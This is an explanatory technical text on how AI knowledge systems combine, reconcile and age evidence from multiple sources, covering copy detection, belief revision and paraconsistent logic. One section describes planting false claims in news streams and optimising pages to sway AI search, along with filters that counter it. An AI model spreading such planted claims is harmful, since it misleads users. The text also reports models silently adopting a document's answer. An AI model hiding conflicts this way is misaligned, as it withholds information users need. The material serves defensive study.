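When several sources support a claim, the system has to know whether they are independent. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and each of two sources is nine times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If they make errors independently, we can multiply:

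odds = 1 × 9 × 9 = 81 to 1

The probability is then about 99%. If the second source copied the first, it would have published the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 90%. A system that counted the copy as a second source would understate the chance of error by a factor of about eight.

To avoid counting the same evidence more than once, a system can trace where each source got its information and count the separate origins. Suppose a hospital letter, a pharmacy list and a referral form all mention a penicillin allergy. If all three took it from the same 2009 note, they support the claim no more than the note alone does.

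A model can recognise that two papers come from the same study and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with clinical trials, each of which may produce several papers. For the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency, the model had the main report of a trial called STRIVE, and the researchers offered it either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. When asked which came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten runs. But when asked to assess the evidence in five separate runs, it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five.

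GPT-5.5 made the same mistake with two other groups of trials. In two further groups, telling it to combine papers by trial reduced the error from four runs in five to none. Five groups are too few to estimate how often the mistake occurs in practice, but the results show that an engineer should test the model's final judgement as well as its ability to identify duplicates.

Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. They then gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models accepted these shares of the claims:

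| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

Attributing identical text to three named outlets made a large difference for the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly to the note. Three copies are worth about one report, and the model accepted 64% of claims with one report but none with the note, so it seems to have treated copied evidence as no evidence. Newer models may behave differently.

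Many sources fall between independence and copying. Two reporters may attend the same press conference and then interview different people. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built an artificial test in which they could calculate the value of such reports exactly. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the researchers vary how strongly errors in reports from the same source go together. If a claim starts at even odds and three reports from one source agree on it, their published weights give these probabilities:

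| Correlation between the reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 65% |

Developers often instruct a model to count each source once. This is correct for copies but discards evidence in the other cases. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated the right probability almost exactly without this instruction, because their prompts described how the reports depended on each other. When given the instruction, both models followed it almost perfectly, and their answers were typically about 21 percentage points off when the reports were independent. If a system has no information about how sources are related, counting each one once is still the cautious choice, though it causes some false rejections.

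### Estimating which sources are reliable

An engineer who knows the right answers can measure a source's reliability by counting its errors. *Truth-discovery* methods are designed to estimate reliability without the answers. They treat a source as reliable if its claims are probably true, and a claim as probably true if reliable sources make it. Because each estimate depends on the other, the methods start by assigning every source the same reliability, estimate which claims are true, use those estimates to update each source's reliability, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

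Suppose five websites list the opening years of 100 bridges. The method first picks the most common year for each bridge. One site matches these years 95% of the time, and two others match them 60% of the time. For the footbridge, the accurate site gives 1932, the two poor sites give 1934, and the remaining sites give nothing. A simple vote favours 1934. If these are the only possible years and the sites make errors independently, the weighted odds for 1932 are

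(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.60 / 0.40)² = 19 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 8.4 to 1

or a probability of about 89%. The method would now lower its estimate for the two poor sites slightly and go through the bridges again.

This procedure doesn't compare the years with the bridges themselves. If most sites repeat the same mistakes, the method will rate them as reliable and mark down the one site that is right. Some methods therefore also estimate which sources copy from each other and give their votes less weight, as Shao and colleagues note. Shared mistakes are a particularly good clue to copying, because careful sites will agree on many correct years anyway, while two sites that give the same wrong years for a dozen bridges probably have a common origin.

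Google researchers attempted something similar for the whole web with Knowledge Vault, which they described in 2014. Their software extracted about 1.6 billion candidate facts from web pages. It estimated the probability of each fact from the pages and extraction programs that produced it, and from how well the fact fitted Freebase, an existing database of facts. It gave about 271 million of them a probability of at least 90%.

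In 2015, Google researchers extended this work to estimate the reliability of websites. They had to separate a website's mistakes from mistakes made by the software that read it, because a correct website looks unreliable if the software misreads its tables. The same problem arises when a language model reads a source, since an error in the model's summary is not evidence against the source.

### Machine-written and planted sources

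A claim in an AI-written source may be another model's guess. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* reports a study in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 web pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written page can be accurate. But suppose an assistant guesses that the footbridge opened in 1934 and then finds the same date in an article that a similar model wrote. If that model was also guessing, citing the article adds almost no evidence for the date.

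Models may be especially likely to accept such errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts a source's error more often when it was already inclined to give the same wrong answer. A mistake by one model will therefore often look plausible to another with similar training.

Other sources are written to influence models. Website owners adapt their pages so that AI search systems will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. A business can use it to make accurate information easier to find, but the same methods can help someone spread a false claim.

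Metales and colleagues simulated such a campaign by inserting false claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles. The claims spread through exact copies, rewrites by a language model, or rewrites with invented details. Software that looks for shared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints in an earlier test but none of the machine rewrites. They therefore added a second check, which measures how many of the names in a report are missing from a similar earlier report. Independent reporters usually mention some new people or places, while a rewrite mostly keeps the old ones.

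Without a filter, phi4 accepted 57 to 67% of the false claims. When the filter left only one report from each group of suspected copies, phi4 accepted 9% of false claims spread by copying, 14% of those spread by rewriting and 34% of those spread by rewriting with invented details. The filter also reduced its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. The filter has two serious gaps. The test of names recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that shared a source but were not machine rewrites, and neither test can detect outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately.

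A label naming a respectable source does not solve this problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing confirms that origin. A system should therefore fetch the document directly from the named publisher before giving the claim extra weight.

### Combining the steps

A conclusion often depends on several premises, each with its own uncertainty. Suppose a traveller can reach an island on Sunday only if the train runs that day (confidence 0.9), it arrives before noon (0.8) and the ferry leaves after noon (0.95). The *weakest-link rule* assigns the conclusion the lowest confidence, 0.8, while the *product rule* multiplies all three to get about 0.68.

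The product is exactly right if each figure is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones hold. It is also right if the steps are independent. If we know nothing about how the steps are related, the figures only limit the answer to a range:

0.9 + 0.8 + 0.95 − 2 = 0.65 ≤ probability of all three ≤ 0.8

The weakest-link figure is therefore the highest probability these premises allow. It is correct only if the other two steps never fail when the weakest one holds. This might be true if the only real danger were an out-of-date timetable covering all three. The two rules also diverge as a chain grows. For ten independent steps at 0.9, the weakest-link rule gives 0.9 and the product rule gives 0.35.

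Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, propose the weakest-link rule for design decisions that programmers make with AI assistants. In their main example, the choice of a database depends on a speed test scored at 0.95, a traffic forecast from a blog post at 0.70 and the vendor's documentation at 0.90. Under the rule, the choice scores 0.70, the lowest of the three, so the team can see that it should improve the forecast first. An average would give 0.85 and hide the forecast's weakness. They also set upper limits by type of evidence. Informal observations, for example, cannot raise a claim above 70%, however many people agree.

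Gilda and Gilda's best argument for the weakest-link rule is that repeating the same evidence should not change the result. Their rule meets this requirement, whereas multiplication lowers the result to 0.81 when a 0.9 premise is counted twice. But each separate premise adds another way for the conclusion to be false, so the probability should usually fall as premises accumulate. Gilda and Gilda call their rule conservative, yet for a conclusion that needs every premise, it gives the highest probability consistent with the figures.

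The weakest-link rule is conservative when several independent sources support the same claim. If each of three independent studies would raise a claim from even odds to 80%, together they raise it to about 98%, but the rule leaves it at 80%. Gilda and Gilda accept this objection but use the rule as a default everywhere because they prefer too little confidence to too much. They have not tested whether the rule's scores predict which decisions turn out well. Their audit of 62 decisions measured only how often the evidence had expired.

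King and colleagues compared the rules on real outcomes. A language model split the claim that an agent had succeeded into parts and gave each part a confidence, and the researchers combined the same confidences using different rules. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate. On 192 business-software tasks, the error was 0.13 for the product rule and 0.28 for the weakest-link rule. On 187 programming tasks, it was 0.11 and 0.20.

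The product rule may have done well partly because the model was overconfident about individual parts and multiplying their scores lowered the total. The weakest-link rule was slightly better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, so it is defensible for deciding what to check first, or when the scores are only grades such as "weak" and "strong". A system that needs a probability for a chain of premises should use the product rule, or a better model of how the steps depend on each other.

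### Does a model's confidence follow the evidence?

Either rule needs a confidence for each step, and engineers often ask a language model to supply it. In Bayesian theory, evidence for a claim should raise that confidence, evidence against it should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o follow this pattern. They asked science, trivia and arithmetic questions with different kinds of evidence and recorded each model's answer and confidence. GPT-4o gave these results on 200 science questions:

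| Evidence supplied | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Explanation altered to be false | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Explanation for another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Correct evidence raised confidence, as it should. But an unrelated passage lowered it by more than six points, slightly more than a false explanation did. In further tests, passages from a completely different field disrupted the models less than unrelated passages from the same field.

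On arithmetic, false explanations raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, even as its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow the Bayesian rule for supporting evidence but don't reliably follow the rules for contrary or irrelevant evidence.

The test has a weakness, because each model stated its confidence in whatever answer it gave. If a false explanation leads a model to a new answer, the explanation would, if true, justify high confidence in that answer. The arithmetic result may therefore show that a model relies too heavily on bad evidence rather than that it ignores evidence. A fairer test would measure the probability a model gives to one fixed answer before and after it sees the evidence.

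Kim and colleagues also varied the apparent quality of the evidence. Explanations from a respected source raised the models' stated confidence more than explanations from an anonymous post did, but accuracy was sometimes higher with the anonymous post. Both models are now old, but an engineer using a newer one can run the same kind of test on her own documents. In the clinic, she could ask the model for the probability that penicillin caused the 2009 rash, add an unrelated page about the patient's eyesight, and ask again. If the figure changes much, the clinic should not use it to decide whether to admit the claim.

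## What should a system do when claims contradict each other?

A knowledge store may contain two well-supported claims that cannot both be true. Suppose a ferry company's timetable lists a Sunday ferry, but the harbour's website lists none. Both sources are usually right, so a travel assistant that checks only whether each claim is well supported could add both to its store. It then needs a policy for handling the contradiction, because a reasoning program that ignores contradictions can reach badly wrong conclusions.

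### How one contradiction spreads

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a single contradiction lets a reasoner prove any claim at all. Let A be "the ferry runs on Sunday" and let B be any other claim, such as "the hotel is free of charge". The proof takes three lines:

1. A, and also not-A (the store contains both).
2. A or B (from A, since an "or" claim needs only one true side).
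3. B (from line 2, since not-A rules out the other side).

Logicians call this *explosion*. People use each of these steps safely every day, and the trouble comes only from the contradiction in the first line. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* avoids it by requiring the facts to be consistent from the start. Nobody can guarantee that for a store that collects claims from many sources, especially since a group of claims can be inconsistent even when any two of them are consistent. In a large lottery, for example, the claims that each ticket will lose and the claim that one ticket will win can't all be true, but any two of them can.

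A system that uses a language model or an ordinary database is more likely to act on whichever claim it happens to retrieve than to draw every possible conclusion from a contradiction. The assistant might sell a ticket after reading the timetable and cancel it after reading the harbour's page. Explosion becomes a real danger if an engineer connects the store to a program that applies classical logic.

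### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

A system can lack evidence for a claim without having evidence against it. If the store contains nothing about a café's Sunday hours, the assistant should abstain. If it contains a photograph of a sign reading "closed on Sundays", the assistant has a reason to deny that the café is open on Sundays.

Many databases treat every claim they do not contain as false, a convention known as the *closed-world assumption*. This works for an airline's list of its own flights, which is complete, but not for an agent's memory, which contains only what the agent happened to come across.

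An unsuccessful search can be evidence against a claim if the search would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. Suppose a library's catalogue lists 99% of its books. If the library owns a certain book, a search will miss it 1% of the time, so finding nothing divides the odds of ownership by 100. If the catalogue listed only 10% of the books, finding nothing would reduce the odds by only 10%.

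### Two kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a claim. A *rebutting* defeater supports the opposite claim, while an *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the original one. Suppose a thermometer on a balcony reads 31 degrees. A second thermometer beside it that reads 19 would rebut the claim that the air is at 31 degrees. Learning that the first thermometer is in direct sunlight would undercut the claim. The air might still be at 31 degrees, but the reading would no longer be a good reason to think so.

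After an undercutting defeater, the system should remove the support that came from the affected source and keep any other support. After a rebutting defeater, it should weigh the evidence on both sides. Confusing the two can lead the system to wrongly treat a statement as known. For example, if a newspaper retracts a report that a company is bankrupt, the retraction does not show that the company is solvent.

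Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If a photograph shows that a parasol was shading the thermometer at the time, the reading counts again.

Some information defeats a claim in both ways. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* gives the example of Nancy, a cephalopod (the group that includes octopuses and squids). Cephalopods usually have no external shell, so Nancy probably has none. If we then learn that she is a nautilus, we can no longer rely on the general rule in her case, and we also know that she has a shell because nautiluses do. This reasoning is *non-monotonic*, meaning that new information can remove a conclusion, whereas adding a premise in classical logic never does.

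### Belief revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known theory of how to restore consistency in 1985. It starts with a set of beliefs, K, that includes everything that follows from them, and defines three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds the claim p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough beliefs that p no longer follows. Revision, K * p, adds p while keeping the set consistent. The *Levi identity*, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two:

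K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

In other words, the system first gives up whatever implies not-p and then adds p.

Suppose the assistant believes that the ferry runs every Sunday and that today is Sunday. Together, these beliefs imply that the ferry runs today. The harbour master then announces that there is no ferry today. Deleting "the ferry runs today" is not enough, because the other two beliefs would imply it again. The assistant has to give up at least one of them, and logic alone does not settle which.

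The theory resolves the conflict by ranking beliefs according to their *entrenchment*, which is how reluctant the reasoner is to give each one up. Calendars are more reliable than ferry timetables, so the assistant keeps "today is Sunday" and gives up "the ferry runs every day". It can then add the announcement without contradiction.

The hardest part in practice is getting the ranking. A store with thousands of claims from different sources has no built-in ranking, and an engineer who uses a language model's confidence instead will make the claims the model is overconfident about the hardest to remove. The original theory also always accepts the new claim, so a hoax announcement would displace a correct timetable. Later versions allow the system to reject new claims. Checking whether a large set of claims is consistent can also take an impractically long time.

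*Beyond Prediction* (Wright, 2025), a theoretical design for AI reasoning systems, treats every contradiction as a structural failure and requires the system to replace beliefs until no contradictions remain. A system should not assert both sides of a contradiction, but if it has to choose at once, on weak evidence, it may discard the true claim. It may also discard a claim needlessly when the two conflict only because the world changed between the times they were made.

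### Truth maintenance

If the announcement turns out to be a hoax, the assistant should go back to its old belief, which is hard if the system has deleted it. Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system*, described in 1979, addresses this by storing the reasons for each claim. A claim is *in* if it currently has a valid reason and *out* otherwise.

A reason can require some claims to be in and others to be out. For example, the assistant might hold that a museum is open today because "today is Tuesday" is in and "the museum has announced a closure" is out. It plans a visit at two o'clock and lunch in the museum's café. If the museum announces a closure, the claim that it is open goes out, and so does every claim that depended on it, unless that claim has another valid reason. If the museum cancels the closure, the assistant can restore the whole plan because it kept the reasons.

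A claim that is out may still be true. When the system has no evidence either way, "the museum is open" and "the museum is closed" are both out.

When a system accepts two contradictory claims, it traces their reasons back to the assumptions they rest on and withdraws one. Tracing narrows down where the error could be, but the system needs a ranking or further evidence to choose well which assumption to withdraw.

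The main drawback is that the system must record a reason for every conclusion. A conventional program can do this because each rule it applies has explicit premises. A language model can list the documents it used, but the list may not match what influenced its answer. If the list omits a document that later proves false, the system will wrongly keep the conclusion that relied on it.

The system must also detect circular reasons. If it accepts "the museum is open" because "its café is open", and accepts the second claim because of the first, it could keep both with no outside evidence. Later designs record every set of assumptions under which a claim would hold, so a program can compare alternatives without choosing between them, but the number of sets can grow exponentially.

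### Belnap's four values

Both of these methods try to resolve the contradiction. The logician Nuel Belnap proposed in 1977 that a computer could instead keep it and limit its effects. For each claim, the computer records separately whether anyone has told it that the claim is true and whether anyone has told it that the claim is false. This gives four values:

| Value of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Value of its negation |
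|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no | false |
| false | no | yes | true |
| both | yes | yes | both |
| neither | no | no | neither |

Here "true" means only that all the evidence so far is in favour. "A and B" has evidence for it if A and B both do, and evidence against it if either does. This gives the following table:

| A and B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | both | neither | false |
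| **A both** | both | both | false | false |
| **A neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |

The odd-looking entry is the one that marks two claims joined by "and" as "false" when the first has evidence both for and against it and the second has no evidence either way. The evidence against the first claim is also evidence against the pair, and no evidence supports the pair as a whole.

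The rules are reversed for "A or B", which has evidence for it if either claim does, and evidence against it only if both do. In the proof about the ferry, the claim that the ferry runs on Sunday has the value *both*. Suppose "the hotel is free of charge" is *false*. Then there is some evidence for "the ferry runs or the hotel is free" and for "the ferry does not run", but none for the hotel claim. Line 3 therefore no longer follows, and the assistant does not expect a free room. Logics that block explosion are called *paraconsistent*.

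A system that gives up line 3 also loses many harmless inferences. If a traveller's keys are in her coat or her bag, and they are not in her coat, she would conclude that they are in her bag. Belnap's logic does not allow this inference, because there might be evidence both for and against "the keys are in the coat". An engineer can allow it again wherever the system has checked for a conflict and found none.

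The four values also don't reflect how strong the evidence is. If one anonymous post contradicts ten inspection reports, the claim still gets the value *both*, so the traveller who asks whether to go to the harbour on Sunday will learn only that the sources disagree.

### Asking a language model for both sides

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply values of this kind to a reasoning program. The program uses separate prompts to check whether the model can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. It runs each prompt several times and takes the majority answer. It then stores the pair of answers and keeps it fixed during reasoning, since a proof could fail if a claim changed value halfway through.

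The model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492. Its explanation was that people already lived there and Norse explorers had arrived earlier, but the date is right for the later European voyages. If the only possible answers had been "true" and "false", the model would have had to choose one.

The researchers prove that a reasoning program with a language model attached still derives exactly the conclusions that follow from its premises in their paraconsistent logic. The proof holds whatever the model answers, so it doesn't protect against a wrong answer.

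They tested the two questions on 400 question-and-answer pairs from SimpleQA and 400 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They used three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones, all now old. The program gave a verdict only if the model verified the answer without refuting it or refuted it without verifying it. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers:

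| Test | Score with one question | Score with two questions | Share judged with two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

On average, the score rose by 0.062, or about six percentage points, while the share of answers judged fell from 100% to about 54%. Asking the two questions also used roughly twice as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

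The comparison favours the new method because it could skip difficult answers, while the single-question method could not. Almost any sensible way of abstaining would raise the score on the remaining answers. To show that asking for both sides has a particular advantage, the researchers would have to compare it with a method that uses a confidence score to skip the same number of answers.

The larger models both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers, and did neither for about 11%. Allen and colleagues interpret the 30% as real inconsistencies in what the models learned, but some may come from the prompts. In one of the longer pairs of prompts, the model was asked to look for evidence supporting the answer in the first question and to build a case against it in the second. With these prompts, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the SimpleQA answers, while the Claude models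 did so for about 20%.

The researchers also applied the method to an artificial knowledge base about medicines, in which they had planted false rules. It had 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs, from which the program derived 712 further claims. GPT-4o then checked the derived claims. For example, a false rule that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive led the program to conclude that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o refuted this, so the program recorded a conflict. The program could still use the conclusion that Valium is a sedative, which came from a correct rule.

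The program found 92 conflicts, including 25 for opioids it had classed as non-addictive and 11 for beta-blockers it had classed as safe for people with asthma. The total overstates the number of separate errors, because a single false rule about opioids can produce a conflict for every opioid in the database. The planted errors also contradicted well-documented medical facts, which a language model is likely to know. The method would be less useful for claims about an individual patient, which the model would usually be unable to verify or refute.

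### When a document contradicts the model

In the medicine test, the model was right and the stored rules were wrong. But assistants often retrieve a document that corrects what the model learned in training. They may also retrieve a false document that contradicts something the model had right. Researchers have found that the model's choice between a document and its training depends on much besides the evidence.

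Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a one-sentence document with a substituted answer to a factual question, such as who directed a film. The table shows how often each model followed the document:

| Model | Document and question only | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
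| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The first two columns cover about 450 questions and the last covers 100 of them. When told to rely only on the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. Changing the instruction therefore reduced how often Claude followed the same sentence from 100% to 8%.

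After giving their own answers, most of the models were less likely to follow the document when the fact was well known. GPT-5.5 followed it for 95% of the most obscure facts and 71% of the best known. But in that condition the models were also told that a new source disagreed, so answering first may not explain the whole change. Without a document, the models had answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to give up.

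Instructions to ignore a document may work less well when the document is longer and more convincing. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer multiple-choice questions using only its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage implausibly contradicted it, and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. One plausible passage attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to the planet's gravity, while an implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

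A model that checks whether a document supports a claim can make the opposite mistake and judge whether the claim is true. The same researchers gave GPT-4o a similar task, judging whether answers matched a reference, and it sometimes relied on its own beliefs instead. It marked one answer wrong for repeating a passage's dangerous advice to put motor oil on a sore tooth, although the task was to answer from the passage.

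Wording alone can determine which source a model follows. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 mostly small models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. For one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" caused a 95-percentage-point change in how often it gave the remembered answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six open-weight models on biomedical questions and found that swapping the order of a correct and a contradictory document also changed their answers and confidence.

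*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match a supplied document when the facts were ones that change over time. A recent document is most likely to be right about such facts, and the model's training is most likely to be out of date.

Whichever source a model follows, it often fails to mention the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected questions that five recent models could reliably answer, then gave the models documents arguing for a wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. The most common failure was to adopt the document's answer without comment. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations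 to the user.

Agents that work in many steps can lose track of a conflict they have already found. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), agents were more than 30 percentage points less accurate when given two passages with contradictory answers than when given two consistent ones. In longer tasks, the agents often detected conflicts early, but several of them rarely acknowledged remaining uncertainty in their wrong final answers. An added instruction often made the agents report uncertainty more frequently but also made them less accurate.

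A system should not silently choose between a document and the model's own answer when they conflict. An engineer can have the model answer before it sees the document, then use a separate program to compare the two and record any disagreement. The model's answer should count for less than the document because it comes without support that anyone can inspect. It can still be a good reason to look for another source, especially when the document contradicts something widely known.

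### The 2009 note and the 2024 test

The clinic's two records could both be true, since a patient can have a rash after amoxicillin in 2009 and a negative allergy test in 2024. They conflict only when someone infers from the rash that the patient is allergic to penicillin and from the test that the patient is not.

The test result is a rebutting defeater for the allergy claim. A record showing that the rash began before the first dose of amoxicillin would be an undercutting defeater. The test result can also have defeaters. For example, if it came from a skin test and the patient had recently taken an antihistamine, the drug might have suppressed a reaction.

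Under belief revision, the assistant would probably give up the allergy claim, because the result of a test designed to detect penicillin allergy should be more entrenched than an inference from a rash. It would also have to give up the rule that a rash after amoxicillin means an allergy, or the note would imply the claim again. The rash would stay in the record. The assistant would then conclude only that the test supports giving penicillin. But if a nurse later found out about the antihistamine, the assistant might no longer have the allergy claim to return to.

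A truth maintenance system would handle that discovery better. It would store the 2009 note as the reason for the allergy claim and accept the claim only while there was no valid negative test. After the 2024 result, it would withdraw the claim and any warning on the prescription screen that depended on it. After news of the antihistamine, it would withdraw the test's conclusion and restore the allergy claim and the warning. This works only if someone has recorded that the warning depends on the note.

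In Belnap's logic, "the patient is allergic to penicillin" would have the value *both*, and so would "this patient can safely take penicillin" if nothing else counted for or against it. The assistant could still use unrelated claims, such as the patient's weight, but it could not recommend for or against the drug. It would show the clinician both records and leave the decision to her.

The clinic could combine the last two methods. When the assistant first finds the conflict, it would mark the claim as *both* and keep the reasons for each side. It should not use the model's own guess to choose a side. Once the clinician has confirmed that the test was valid, the assistant would withdraw the allergy claim and whatever depends on it.

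## How long does an admitted claim stay good?

The clinic's two records may disagree only because fifteen years separate them. A patient can be allergic to a drug in 2009 and no longer allergic in 2024. So a claim that passed every test when the system admitted it can later become a bad premise.

Suppose a delivery assistant has stored a shop's address. If the shop moves, the assistant should *supersede* the old address, because it was correct until the move. If someone typed the wrong address, the assistant should *retract* it, which means withdrawing the claim for every period, and recheck any conclusions based on it. If nobody has confirmed the address for ten years, the assistant has no reason to think it false, but it should look for newer evidence before sending a parcel there.

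### Updating and revising

In 1991, the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed that correcting beliefs about an unchanged world follows different logical rules from adjusting beliefs to a world that has changed. The first is called belief revision and the second is called *update*.

Suppose an assistant knows that exactly one of a museum's two cafés is open, but not which. It then receives the message "the garden café is open". If the message describes how things already were, the assistant should revise by ruling out the possibility that only the hall café was open, and conclude that the hall café is closed.

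If the message means that staff have just opened the garden café, the assistant should update, which means taking each situation it thought possible and making the smallest change that opens the garden café. If only the garden café was open before, nothing changes, and if only the hall café was open, both are open now. The assistant therefore can't tell whether the hall café is open.

A system needs to distinguish changes from corrections. "We have moved to Mill Street" reports a change, and "we are on Mill Street, not Hill Street" is probably a correction. "Our address is Mill Street" could be either. In that case, the system can use the new address from now on, but it should leave open whether the old one was ever right until it has more information.

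### Two time lines

A database can represent both changes and corrections if it stores valid time and record time separately. Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn described this arrangement in 1985, and the standard database language SQL has supported it since 2011. Suppose an assistant learns on 10 January 2026 that a traveller's friend Ana has lived in Porto since 2021. On 5 April it learns that she moved to Lisbon on 1 March. Its table would then look like this:

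| Row | Claim | True from | True until | Held from | Held until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana lives in Porto | 2021 | no known end | 10 January 2026 | 5 April 2026 |
| 2 | Ana lives in Porto | 2021 | 1 March 2026 | 5 April 2026 | still held |
| 3 | Ana lives in Lisbon | 1 March 2026 | no known end | 5 April 2026 | still held |

To find where Ana lives now, the program looks for a row that it still holds and that is true today. Row 3 gives Lisbon. To find which city the system had on record for her on 20 March, it looks for a row that it held then and that covers that date. Row 1 gives Porto. To find where she actually lived on 20 March, it uses the rows it holds now, which give Lisbon. The difference between the last two answers would explain why the assistant sent her birthday card to Porto.

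If the assistant had instead learned that Ana never lived in Porto, it would close row 1 on 5 April without adding row 2. It would still keep row 1 as a record of its mistake, because without it an engineer could no longer explain the card.

### Questions about the past

Like the traveller's old flight date, Porto is out of date but still needed for questions about the past, such as "where did Ana move from?" Under the scoring rules in *PACMI* (2026), which concerns outdated memories in agents, an answer to such a question may use an outdated memory and counts as an error only if it presents that memory as current. When a fact has changed, *MemConflict* (2026) also checks whether the answer puts the old and new values in the right order.

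Models often lose track of that order in long conversations. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemOps*, tested seven models on simulated conversations in which users corrected or withdrew information. When the relevant conversation came just before the question, the models reconstructed the sequence of changes correctly 74 to 93% of the time. When the researchers scattered it through a history of about 61,000 tokens, this fell to between 21 and 60%. In the same long histories, the models still picked the right value from several similar ones at least 87% of the time. A system that keeps dated rows can sort them to recover the sequence instead of relying on the model.

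### A simple model of ageing

When a system has no news about a claim, it can estimate from the claim's age how likely the claim is to be true still. Suppose half of all facts of a certain kind change within h years, and that they change at a steady rate. Then:

probability that a fact has not changed after t years = 0.5^(t/h)

If the half-life h is four years, a two-year-old fact is still true with probability 0.5^(2/4), or about 0.71. The probability is about 0.84 after one year and 0.25 after eight. These figures assume that the fact was true when the system recorded it. If the probability of that was only 0.95, the two-year figure falls to about 0.67.

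An engineer can also use the formula to decide when to check again. With the same h, the probability falls to 90% after about seven months.

Many facts change at an uneven rate. A mayor elected to a fixed four-year term will probably still be in office two years later, but may not be after the next election. The rate also varies between groups. Students, for example, move house more often than pensioners. An engineer who uses one rate for all home addresses will trust students' addresses for too long and check pensioners' too often.

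The formula also leaves out the chance that the system would have heard about a change. Suppose it hears about 80% of changes. Out of 100 two-year-old claims, about 29 have changed, and the system has heard about 23 of those. About 92% of the remaining claims (71 of 77) are still true. Hearing nothing is therefore good evidence that an address is still correct if a friend would have corrected it, but weak evidence if nobody has used the address in years.

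Some memory systems have a similar-looking decay formula, but it controls how strongly the system keeps a memory rather than estimating whether the claim is true. In *FadeMem* (2026), a new memory that contradicts an old one weakens it exponentially according to the difference in their ages, up to a limit. If a shop announces its move the day after the system stored its address, the formula barely weakens the old address, even though it is now wrong.

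### Expiry dates

A simpler approach is to give each claim a date after which the system must check it again. Some sources supply the date, such as a timetable that is valid until October. For the mayor's name, the system can use the date of the next election. For other claims, an engineer can calculate a date from past rates of change or guess one.

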